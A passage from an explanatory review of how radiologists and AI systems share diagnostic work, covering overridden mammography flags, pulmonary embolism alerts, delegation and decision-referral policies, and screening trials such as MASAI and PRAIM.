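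Earlier mammograms were another reason to dismiss a flag. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A panel that sees a spot unchanged after three years will usually dismiss it, knowing that the AI couldn't make this comparison. That reasoning is sound on average, but some cancers grow so slowly that they show no visible change in that time.

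The software also showed the panels only a box, without a score or a label saying whether it had found a lump or calcifications. The readers saw the box after studying the images themselves, as Kim's radiologists had, and this order may make people more likely to keep their first opinion. The readers said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases. Of the 21 who answered a survey at the end, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable on calcifications, and 12 thought it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

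Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. Each had watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 training cases with the correct answers. During the study they got no feedback about which women had cancer, and 93% of the cases they arbitrated came from women without it. They would have found it hard to learn from such cases when to believe the AI.

### Is it an error to dismiss a cancer nobody can see?

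Recall plainly could detect 13 of the cancers, because the centres had originally recalled those women and diagnosed them. The study's panels would have sent them home. It is harder to judge whether recall would have found the other 80, because a tumour that becomes a lump two years after screening may have been too small to see at the time, or may not have existed.

Some of the AI's successes on later cancers must also be luck. It flagged 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance. It actually flagged about 105, so it was detecting something in many of them, but perhaps a quarter of those flags would have occurred anyway. The companion study's location results are consistent with this. When the AI flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the correct spot only 58% of the time.

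Radiologists who review mammograms taken before an interval cancer was diagnosed often find no abnormality. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), reviewers saw none in 69% of 119 cases from a Swiss programme. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that reviewers classed 13% of the interval cancers in one British group as missed, compared with about 20% across the UK programme.

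These shares depend on the criteria reviewers use. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, an American study, distinguishes between outright reading errors, faint signs that a radiologist should have acted on, and faint signs that didn't justify action. Hindsight also affects the shares, because a reviewer who knows that cancer followed will look harder at a faint sign than a radiologist with another hundred mammograms to read.

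The cancers that AI flags are probably easier to see than the average interval cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cases from three-dimensional mammography that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. They saw no sign of cancer in 12 of the 19 cases scored 7 or below, compared with 7 of the 27 scored higher. The sample is small and some of the signs were vague, but these results make it unlikely that all 28 interval cancers in Warren's study were invisible.

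A radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot acts reasonably in dismissing the flag, but the screening programme may still have made an error. The panel's decision to overrule the AI delayed a woman's treatment by months or years if an ultrasound or MRI scan that week would have shown the tumour, and did her no harm if the scan would have been clear. None of these studies did the scan, so the number of harmful wrong overrides in Warren's study lies somewhere between 13 and 93. The top of that range is unlikely because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 women, although further tests sometimes find a cancer that nobody was looking for.

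AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a proposal to offer women supplemental screening when the AI score is high but the radiologist sees no sign of cancer. This would give radiologists an option between acting fully on a flag and dismissing it. It would also provide the missing evidence on what dismissed flags turn out to be.

Longer follow-up can show whether radiologists were right to dismiss an AI finding. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports on a Dutch study of 42,100 women. Interval and later cancers made up 22% of the cancers that the AI detected by itself, but only 3% of those that two radiologists detected. ScreenTrustCAD counted only cancers diagnosed within three months, so it would have missed later ones. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian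 study, examined mammograms with AI scores in the top 5% from women who were still free of cancer after two more screening rounds.

### Blood clots in routine care

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists who had used an AI system for up to five years. The radiologists were looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. To find a clot, the radiologist searches hundreds of CT images for dark gaps in vessels that an injected dye has turned white.

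The data cover 117,063 scans from eight sites of a large American academic health system between 2012 and 2024, with 389 radiologists signing the reports. The sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. It gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a scan shows a clot. If the answer is yes, it moves the scan up the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it worked as a check during reading.

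The team used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each signed report and compared it with the AI's answer. A disagreement therefore means only that the final report differed from the AI's answer. Nobody recorded what the radiologist thought before seeing that answer, and no expert panel judged whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

Radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. They rejected the AI's finding in about 16% of the scans where it reported a clot. Radiologists found a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans where the AI reported none, depending on whether one averages over scans or over radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham's team concludes that radiologists accept negative AI reads more readily than positive ones.

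That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages. In 1.7% of all scans only the AI found a clot, and in 1.6% only the radiologist did, so the disagreements were almost evenly split. The earlier percentages look lopsided because negative AI reads are more than eight times as common as positive ones. Two equally good readers who never saw each other's answers would produce the same pattern.

### Fewer rejections over time

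In the software's first year of use, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of its positive reads. That share fell to about 12% by the second year and then levelled off. They overrode 2% to 3% of its negative reads throughout.

The paper offers several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully (automation bias). They may also have feared the legal consequences of ignoring a flag. The jury experiments make this last explanation plausible, and their results suggest that such fear would lead radiologists to reject fewer positive reads but override negative ones about as often as before. The same pattern would appear if radiologists had learned that the system rarely raises false alarms.

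The overall diagnosis rate hardly changed, at 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it, and the team saw no shift in the monthly rates. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so if radiologists went from rejecting 30% of those flags to rejecting 12%, they should have diagnosed roughly 2 more clots per 100 scans, an increase of about a fifth. Perhaps changes in the patients or the scans made the software's flags match the radiologists' own diagnoses more closely. If so, the radiologists may have changed their behaviour less than the falling rejection rate suggests.

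Rejection rates differed widely between radiologists. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's positive reads, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is real, but it is exaggerated because many radiologists saw few positive reads. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and so saw about seven positive reads a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each one, about four in ten of those who saw seven would reject none, and nearly a quarter of those who saw only two would reject at least half.

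Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive reads and male radiologists rejected 18.0% (p = 0.037). The team tested several traits, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance. Neither experience nor the number of scans a radiologist had read made a clear difference, as Yu and colleagues also found in the chest X-ray experiment.

The software also logged how often radiologists rested the cursor on the AI's key image. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of its positive reads. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%. The paper suggests that the 8% group ignored the AI, while the 45% group examined its reads closely and found reasons to reject some of them. The log can't show which group was right more often.

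### When only the radiologist saw a clot

Radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot after the AI had reported none. Of these patients, 9.4% had another scan within 30 days, compared with 3.5% of those for whom both the radiologist and the AI had found no clot. When the patients in the first group were rescanned, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of cases, only the radiologist found one in 31%, and both found one in 15%.

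A clear second scan is weak evidence against the first diagnosis, because doctors treat clots with blood thinners and a clot can dissolve before the second scan. The best comparison is with patients in whom both the radiologist and the AI had originally found a clot. Only 36% of those who returned had a clot that both could still see. The 54% therefore doesn't show that over half of these overrides were wrong.

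The numbers are also small. The percentages imply that 48 patients returned after a radiologist alone had found a clot, and about 26 after a radiologist had rejected the AI's positive read. In 8 of those 26, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed since. Patients who need a second scan within a month are likely to be sicker or harder to diagnose than the other 96%, so even a larger sample of them wouldn't give the error rate for all overrides.

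Death rates also can't show whether the radiologists or the AI was right. They stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, but the two disagreed on only 3.3% of scans. Even serious mistakes on those scans would hardly change the overall death rate, which depends much more on patients' age, illnesses and treatment.

Without an independent diagnosis, the records can't show who was right when the radiologists and the AI disagreed. If the radiologists were always right, the AI missed about 15% of clots, 16% of its positive reads were false, and every rejection was a correct override. If the AI was always right, the radiologists missed about 16% of clots, and every rejection was a wrong override that left a dangerous clot untreated. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but the agreement rates would be the same in both cases. A panel of specialists could narrow the range considerably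 by re-reading the roughly 2,000 disputed scans without knowing what the AI or the radiologists had concluded.

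## Workflows designed to recover the lost accuracy

Hospitals can let the software decide some cases by itself, or change what clinicians see and when they see it, without waiting for clinicians to get better at judging AI reads. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from simulations, in which researchers apply a new rule to old cases. Only a few have been tested in live screening.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

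*Delegation* is a rule that assigns each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone or to an assisted clinician. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which assignment would have worked best for their chest X-rays if the rule could use only the AI's probability:

1. They weighed false alarms against missed conditions in the way the radiologists' own recommendations implied.
2. At each level of AI probability, they estimated the average harm from errors under each of the three arrangements.
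3. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, roughly what they had paid, and the AI's at zero.
4. They put a dollar value on a missed condition and gave each case to the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of errors and time.
5. They repeated the calculation for a wide range of dollar values.

If a missed condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case of airspace opacity. At $100 per missed condition, paying a radiologist $10 to read each case is worthwhile only if it prevents the equivalent of at least 10 missed conditions per 100 cases. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to about 12 missed conditions per 100 cases, and the AI's total was roughly similar, so a radiologist would have to eliminate most of the AI's errors.

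The policy leaves cases to the AI when it is confident that nothing is wrong and sends the cases where it is unsure to radiologists. Seeing the AI's output did help radiologists on the confident cases, but the AI alone still did better. As the value assigned to a missed condition rises, radiologists take over more cases, up to 51%, and they would read most of these without seeing the AI's output. The version of the policy with the fewest errors improves on radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per patient.

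A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would work with the AI far more often. Even then, if a missed condition were valued at $10,000, the policy would leave 21% of cases to the AI, because the radiologist would reach the same decision as the AI.

No radiologist has worked under this policy. The policy also handles only one condition at a time. The AI might rule out an opacity on an X-ray with high confidence but have low confidence about the heart, and a radiologist who opens the image to check the heart loses much of the time saved. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they know they receive only the difficult ones. The AI would probably get fewer cases if other participants set the reference standard, because it performed worse against that standard.

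### A policy tested on new people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to predict how people would perform under a delegation policy and tested the predictions on a fact-checking task, not a medical one. Participants recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

The method needs only one curve, V(x), which is how often people are right after seeing an AI probability of x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then:

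**let the AI decide if the larger of x and 1 − x is above V(x)**

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They did better than the AI only when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and outside that range they would have done better by copying it. At a probability of 0.5, the AI is no better than a coin toss, while people shown that figure were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide those cases.

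In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants worked under several policies.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI | 68.9% |
| People, always seeing the AI | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% |

Delegation beat both the AI alone and people who always saw its output. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, and the 0.2-point gap could be chance. This resembles the chest X-ray result, except that when people made every decision, seeing the AI's output clearly helped the fact-checkers but didn't help the radiologists on average.

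The first-stage curve predicted the accuracy of every policy to within 1.6 points. It relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases the policy sends them. Amin and colleagues object that this typically fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping evidence. The overlap was small in fact-checking, because GPT-4o had no internet access and participants looked up nearly two-thirds of the statements. It is larger in radiology, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray. Even in fact-checking, people working without the AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. A hospital would need to run its own second stage to use the method safely.

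The benefit of delegation may also shrink as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The best policy would still send many statements to people, but it would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

### The same X-rays with a different answer

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) returned to the chest X-ray data in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, using a rule based on both the image and the AI's probability. Their model predicts how well each of the three arrangements would do on a particular X-ray. A hospital can enter the current cost of a radiologist's time and get new assignments without retraining the model.

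The team used the 159 radiologists who had read each patient once. They trained the model on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65. The score in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the reported probability and the experts' verdict, so higher is better. This version does not count radiologists' time as a cost.

| Who decides | Airspace opacity | Cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|
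| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Assisted radiologist, every case | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Gao's rule | 0.795 | 0.768 |

The rule from Gao's team involved a radiologist in 94% of the opacity cases, compared with at most 51% under the policy from Agarwal's team, probably because the two teams measured different things. Gao and colleagues scored the probabilities, and CheXpert's were too high on average, which lowers its score even when it ranks patients well. Agarwal and colleagues scored the harm from the resulting decisions. A hospital could therefore draw opposite conclusions about staffing from the same data, depending on which measure it used. Recalibrating the software first might bring the two results closer together.

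The paper reports that its rule scored about 0.025 higher for each condition than the best single arrangement for both, which was to have an assisted radiologist read every X-ray. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, though, the AI alone did just as well as the rule, which called in a radiologist for 79% of cases. For opacity, no single arrangement matched the rule, but the gain comes from only 65 X-rays. It also disappears if radiologists' time is expensive enough. Once a reading costs 0.10 on the same scale as the score, the rule gives every case to the AI.

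### Confidence rules for mammograms

Screening is a natural place to try delegation because nearly all the images are normal. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a design they call *decision referral*. The software scores each examination and classes those below a lower cut-off as normal and those above an upper cut-off as suspicious. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's score.

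The team applied this rule to old examinations for which it had the radiologists' original decisions. The results below come from 82,851 examinations at two German sites that had supplied no training images.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologists overall. The combination beat both because the AI was better than the radiologists on the examinations it was confident about, and the radiologists read the rest. With these cut-offs, the AI correctly cleared 63% of the normal examinations without a radiologist. A different pair of cut-offs raised sensitivity to 93.3% but lowered specificity to 91.0%. Another pair cleared 74% of normal examinations with about the same sensitivity as a radiologist.

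The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI read. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists might reject correct reads, and they call for training and monitoring to avoid repeating the experience with older detection software. The German PRAIM study later put a similar design into practice, and radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. Some of those rejections must have been right, but the simulated gain in sensitivity depends on radiologists never rejecting a correct alert.

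Also, every cancer in the test set had been found by screening, so the results can't show whether the AI would have caught interval cancers. The simulation stopped before the consensus conference, where NHS panels removed most of the AI's advantage in the study by Warren and colleagues. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a related design called *hybrid reading*, in which software estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. The AI decides on recall when it is confident, and two radiologists read everything else, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The team tried eight measures of uncertainty. One, illustrated in Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography*, is the entropy of the average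 probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so radiologists read the cases with middling probabilities, much as they do under Leibig's two cut-offs.

MedImaging's *AI hybrid strategy improves mammogram interpretation* reports that the data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team set the cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on the other. Hybrid reading found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that both rates were unchanged from standard reading, while radiologists' workload fell by 38%. This was again a simulation on past examinations, and it saved time without improving accuracy.

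Accuracy may not have improved because radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about, as Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Delegation improves accuracy most when people are good at the cases the AI finds hard, so it helps less if both struggle with the same mammograms. It can still prevent some serious errors. Healthcare in Europe shows two women with invasive cancer whom the AI alone would not have recalled, but whose scores were uncertain enough to send their mammograms to radiologists.

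Verboom's team, quoted in AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications*, suggests a more cautious version in which the AI would decide alone only when the probability of cancer is low and the AI is confident. This protects women from needless recalls by an overconfident AI, but radiologists would still review every mammogram the AI flags as suspicious and could dismiss correct flags as before.

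### Designs that leave recall to radiologists

Live screening programmes have mostly kept people in charge of recall. Three European studies used AI in different ways. MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, used it to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng and colleagues, 2023) used AI in Hungary to check mammograms that two radiologists had already cleared. PRAIM used AI to label normal examinations and to warn radiologists who had cleared a suspicious one.

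| Study | How the AI affects reading | Who decides on recall | Comparison | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one reads the others | Radiologists, who can see the AI's risk score | Women randomly assigned to standard double reading | 29% more |
| Ng and colleagues | An extra radiologist reviews mammograms that only the AI flagged | The extra radiologist | The same women's double reading | 24 more |
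| PRAIM | A radiologist who clears a suspicious mammogram gets an alert | Radiologists in a consensus conference | Women whose radiologists read without AI, not randomised | About 18% more |

MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it assigned women at random and followed them until the next screening round. Its 2026 report in *The Lancet* gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more harmless cancers could raise sensitivity, but it would not reduce interval cancers. The fall in interval cancers was small and uncertain, so the trial does not settle whether harmless cancers explain the higher sensitivity.

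In the Hungarian design, the AI can flag only women whom two radiologists have already cleared, so it can add recalls for further tests but can't cancel any. Its benefit is easy to count because double reading alone would have missed all 24 women at that screening. The design also requires extra reading and leads to some needless recalls.

PRAIM's result depends more on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI-supported viewer for each examination, and they used it more often for those the AI had tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0. Adjusting for the AI's predictions and for which radiologists had read the images widened the gap from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* includes a reassuring check,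 in which the same method found almost no difference between groups where none was expected. But over half of the adjusted gain, 0.6 per 1,000, came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. The gain in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be due to chance.

### Why more cancers found doesn't mean fewer wrong overrides

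These studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't. Wrong overrides affect a different comparison, between assisted radiologists and the AI alone. In the invented 100-case example at the start, assistance raised the clinician's score from 80 to 85, but the clinician still overrode nine correct AI reads.

In PRAIM, about 19% of the alerts that radiologists accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. If the rate among the 1,156 alerts they rejected had been a quarter of that, they would have dismissed about 55 correct alerts. The study would still have reported the same gain, because nobody investigated those women at the time.

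A workflow's design can also make wrong overrides hard to detect. In the Hungarian study, if the extra radiologist dismissed a correct flag and declined to recall the woman, her outcome was the same as it would have been under ordinary double reading, so the dismissal counts as no change rather than a loss. MASAI's interval cancer totals don't reveal such dismissals either. To find them, researchers would have to link each later cancer to the AI's original read and the radiologist's response.

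### Reading the image before seeing the AI

A less drastic change is to make clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

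Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer therefore protects against automation bias but leads to more wrong overrides. It makes sense when the AI is often wrong in disagreements, but does harm when the AI is usually right. Hospitals with good software may therefore have to choose between accuracy and legal protection, because mock jurors were much more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan first.

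With PRAIM's alert, too, radiologists first read the examination independently. The alert appeared so rarely that they had less reason to dismiss it by habit than users of older software that marked almost every mammogram. They also took the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the AI classified as highly suspicious and 16 seconds on those it tagged as normal.

### Training, feedback and adjusted scores

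Better training might make such redesigns unnecessary, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, fact-checkers learned beforehand that the AI's probabilities were accurate, and after every statement they saw the correct answer beside the AI's probability and their own. With practice they got faster but hardly more accurate, and they still did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident.

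The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment rather than distrust of the AI. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The paper's model of their answers suggests that they gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but far too much to their own evidence. If clinicians make the same mistake, a training course that praises the software's accuracy won't address it. Showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain might work better. Dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues accepted more of the AI's correct answers after receiving their own results, though they judged only 100 images each.

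It is hard for radiologists to learn when to override the AI from screening work alone. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist reads about 1,700 mammograms to see ten cancers, and few of those ten will involve a disagreement with the AI. Interval cancers are diagnosed a year or more later. Useful feedback would have to come from a prepared set of past cases with known outcomes and many disagreements with the AI.

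Software could also compensate for underweighting by exaggerating its confidence. Gao and colleagues simulated this for two everyday judgement tasks, using a model fitted to real people's responses. Adjusting the displayed confidence raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on one task and from 72.2% to 73.3% on the other. The AI alone was still more accurate on both tasks, though by only a tenth of a percentage point on the first. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warn that any benefit may wear off once people learn that the numbers are inflated. Exaggeration would also be a poor fit for radiologists who count shared evidence twice, because it would worsen their errors on some cases. And it would mean showing doctors a probability of disease that the hospital knows to be false.

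### How assumptions about people change a simulation

Simulations need an assumption about how clinicians respond to AI, and that assumption can determine which workflow looks best. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction* (Frazer et al., 2024) simulated five ways of adding AI to an Australian breast screening programme in which two readers assess each examination and a third settles disagreements. Using the AI as the second reader, or to filter out examinations it classified with very high confidence, raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points and reduced human readings by 48% to 81%.

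For those results, the team assumed that the AI did not influence the radiologists. They then ran versions in which readers tended to favour the AI's answer. This automation bias made pathways with several readers less accurate but made a single reader with AI more accurate.

Copying the AI can help a radiologist who reads alone but hurt a pair who would otherwise read independently. In a simplified example, each radiologist misses 20% of cancers and the AI misses 15%. A radiologist who reads alone and always copies the AI will miss 15%. Two independent radiologists, either of whom can flag a cancer, will both miss only 4% (20% of 20%), but if both copy the AI, they will miss 15%. Real readers tend to miss the same faint cancers, so two of them would miss more than 4%, but the advantage of a second opinion still depends on its independence.

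The same reasoning applies to wrong overrides. A radiologist who persistently ignores the AI loses the benefit of its help when reading alone, but may be a useful check when the AI is already one of the two readers. Training every radiologist to follow the AI more closely could therefore improve screening programmes that use a single reader but weaken those that use the AI as one of two.

### Should clinicians and AI work apart?

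Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment with Agarwal, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for a clearer division of labour in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). They propose three arrangements. The AI can work before the radiologist, for example by gathering the patient's history. It can work afterwards, for example by drafting the report. Or the two can divide the cases, with the AI handling some alone. Rajpurkar and Topol base their proposal on evidence that doctors who see AI output often fail to benefit from it, but they do not test the arrangements in a trial. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately.

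The case for separation is strongest when the AI is confident. In both the chest X-ray data and the fact-checking experiment, people who saw a confident AI prediction did worse than the AI alone. Separation also saves time on every case the AI decides, while the chest X-ray readers were no faster when they saw its output. A radiologist who never sees the AI's output also can't count the same evidence twice or stop searching because the software found nothing.

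The main argument for assisted reading is that clinicians have information the software lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, a simple formula that combined each radiologist's probability with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI gives up that advantage on every case the AI decides. A rule based only on the AI's score ignores the patient's history. If a patient with a fever and a new cough had an X-ray that scored 0.05, the AI would decide the case alone, although a doctor who knew about the symptoms might look again at a faint patch. Software that could read the medical record would weaken this objection, but the systems in these studies couldn't.

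Clinicians who use AI also catch some of its most dangerous errors. In the clinical study by Winkler and colleagues, dermatologists who used AI found all seven melanomas that it missed. A clinic that let the software clear lesions by itself would have lost this safeguard, at least for the lesions the software cleared with confidence.

PRAIM calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Compared with reading without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in those examinations, about one for every 13,000 women screened, and these would have been missed. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before, even though cancer would be about twice as common among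 them. Judging by the study's average times, skipping the tagged examinations would save a little under half of all reading time, because radiologists already read them more quickly than the rest.

Role separation combines two proposals that need different evidence. The first is to let the AI decide some cases alone, which simulations in chest X-ray and mammography support, at least for saving time. PRAIM's calculation suggests that the loss in detection could be small. The second is to hide the AI's output from clinicians on the cases they keep, and the support for this is much weaker. Hiding the output made no measurable difference to the fact-checkers once the AI had decided the cases where its confidence was high. In the X-ray data re-analysed by Gao and colleagues, an AI-assisted radiologist was the best single arrangement when time was not counted.

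A workflow can also tell radiologists that the AI has passed a case to them without showing its prediction. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and others in which people could do better with this arrangement. A radiologist who knows only that the software was unsure has a reason to look more carefully but no number to overweight, underweight or count twice.
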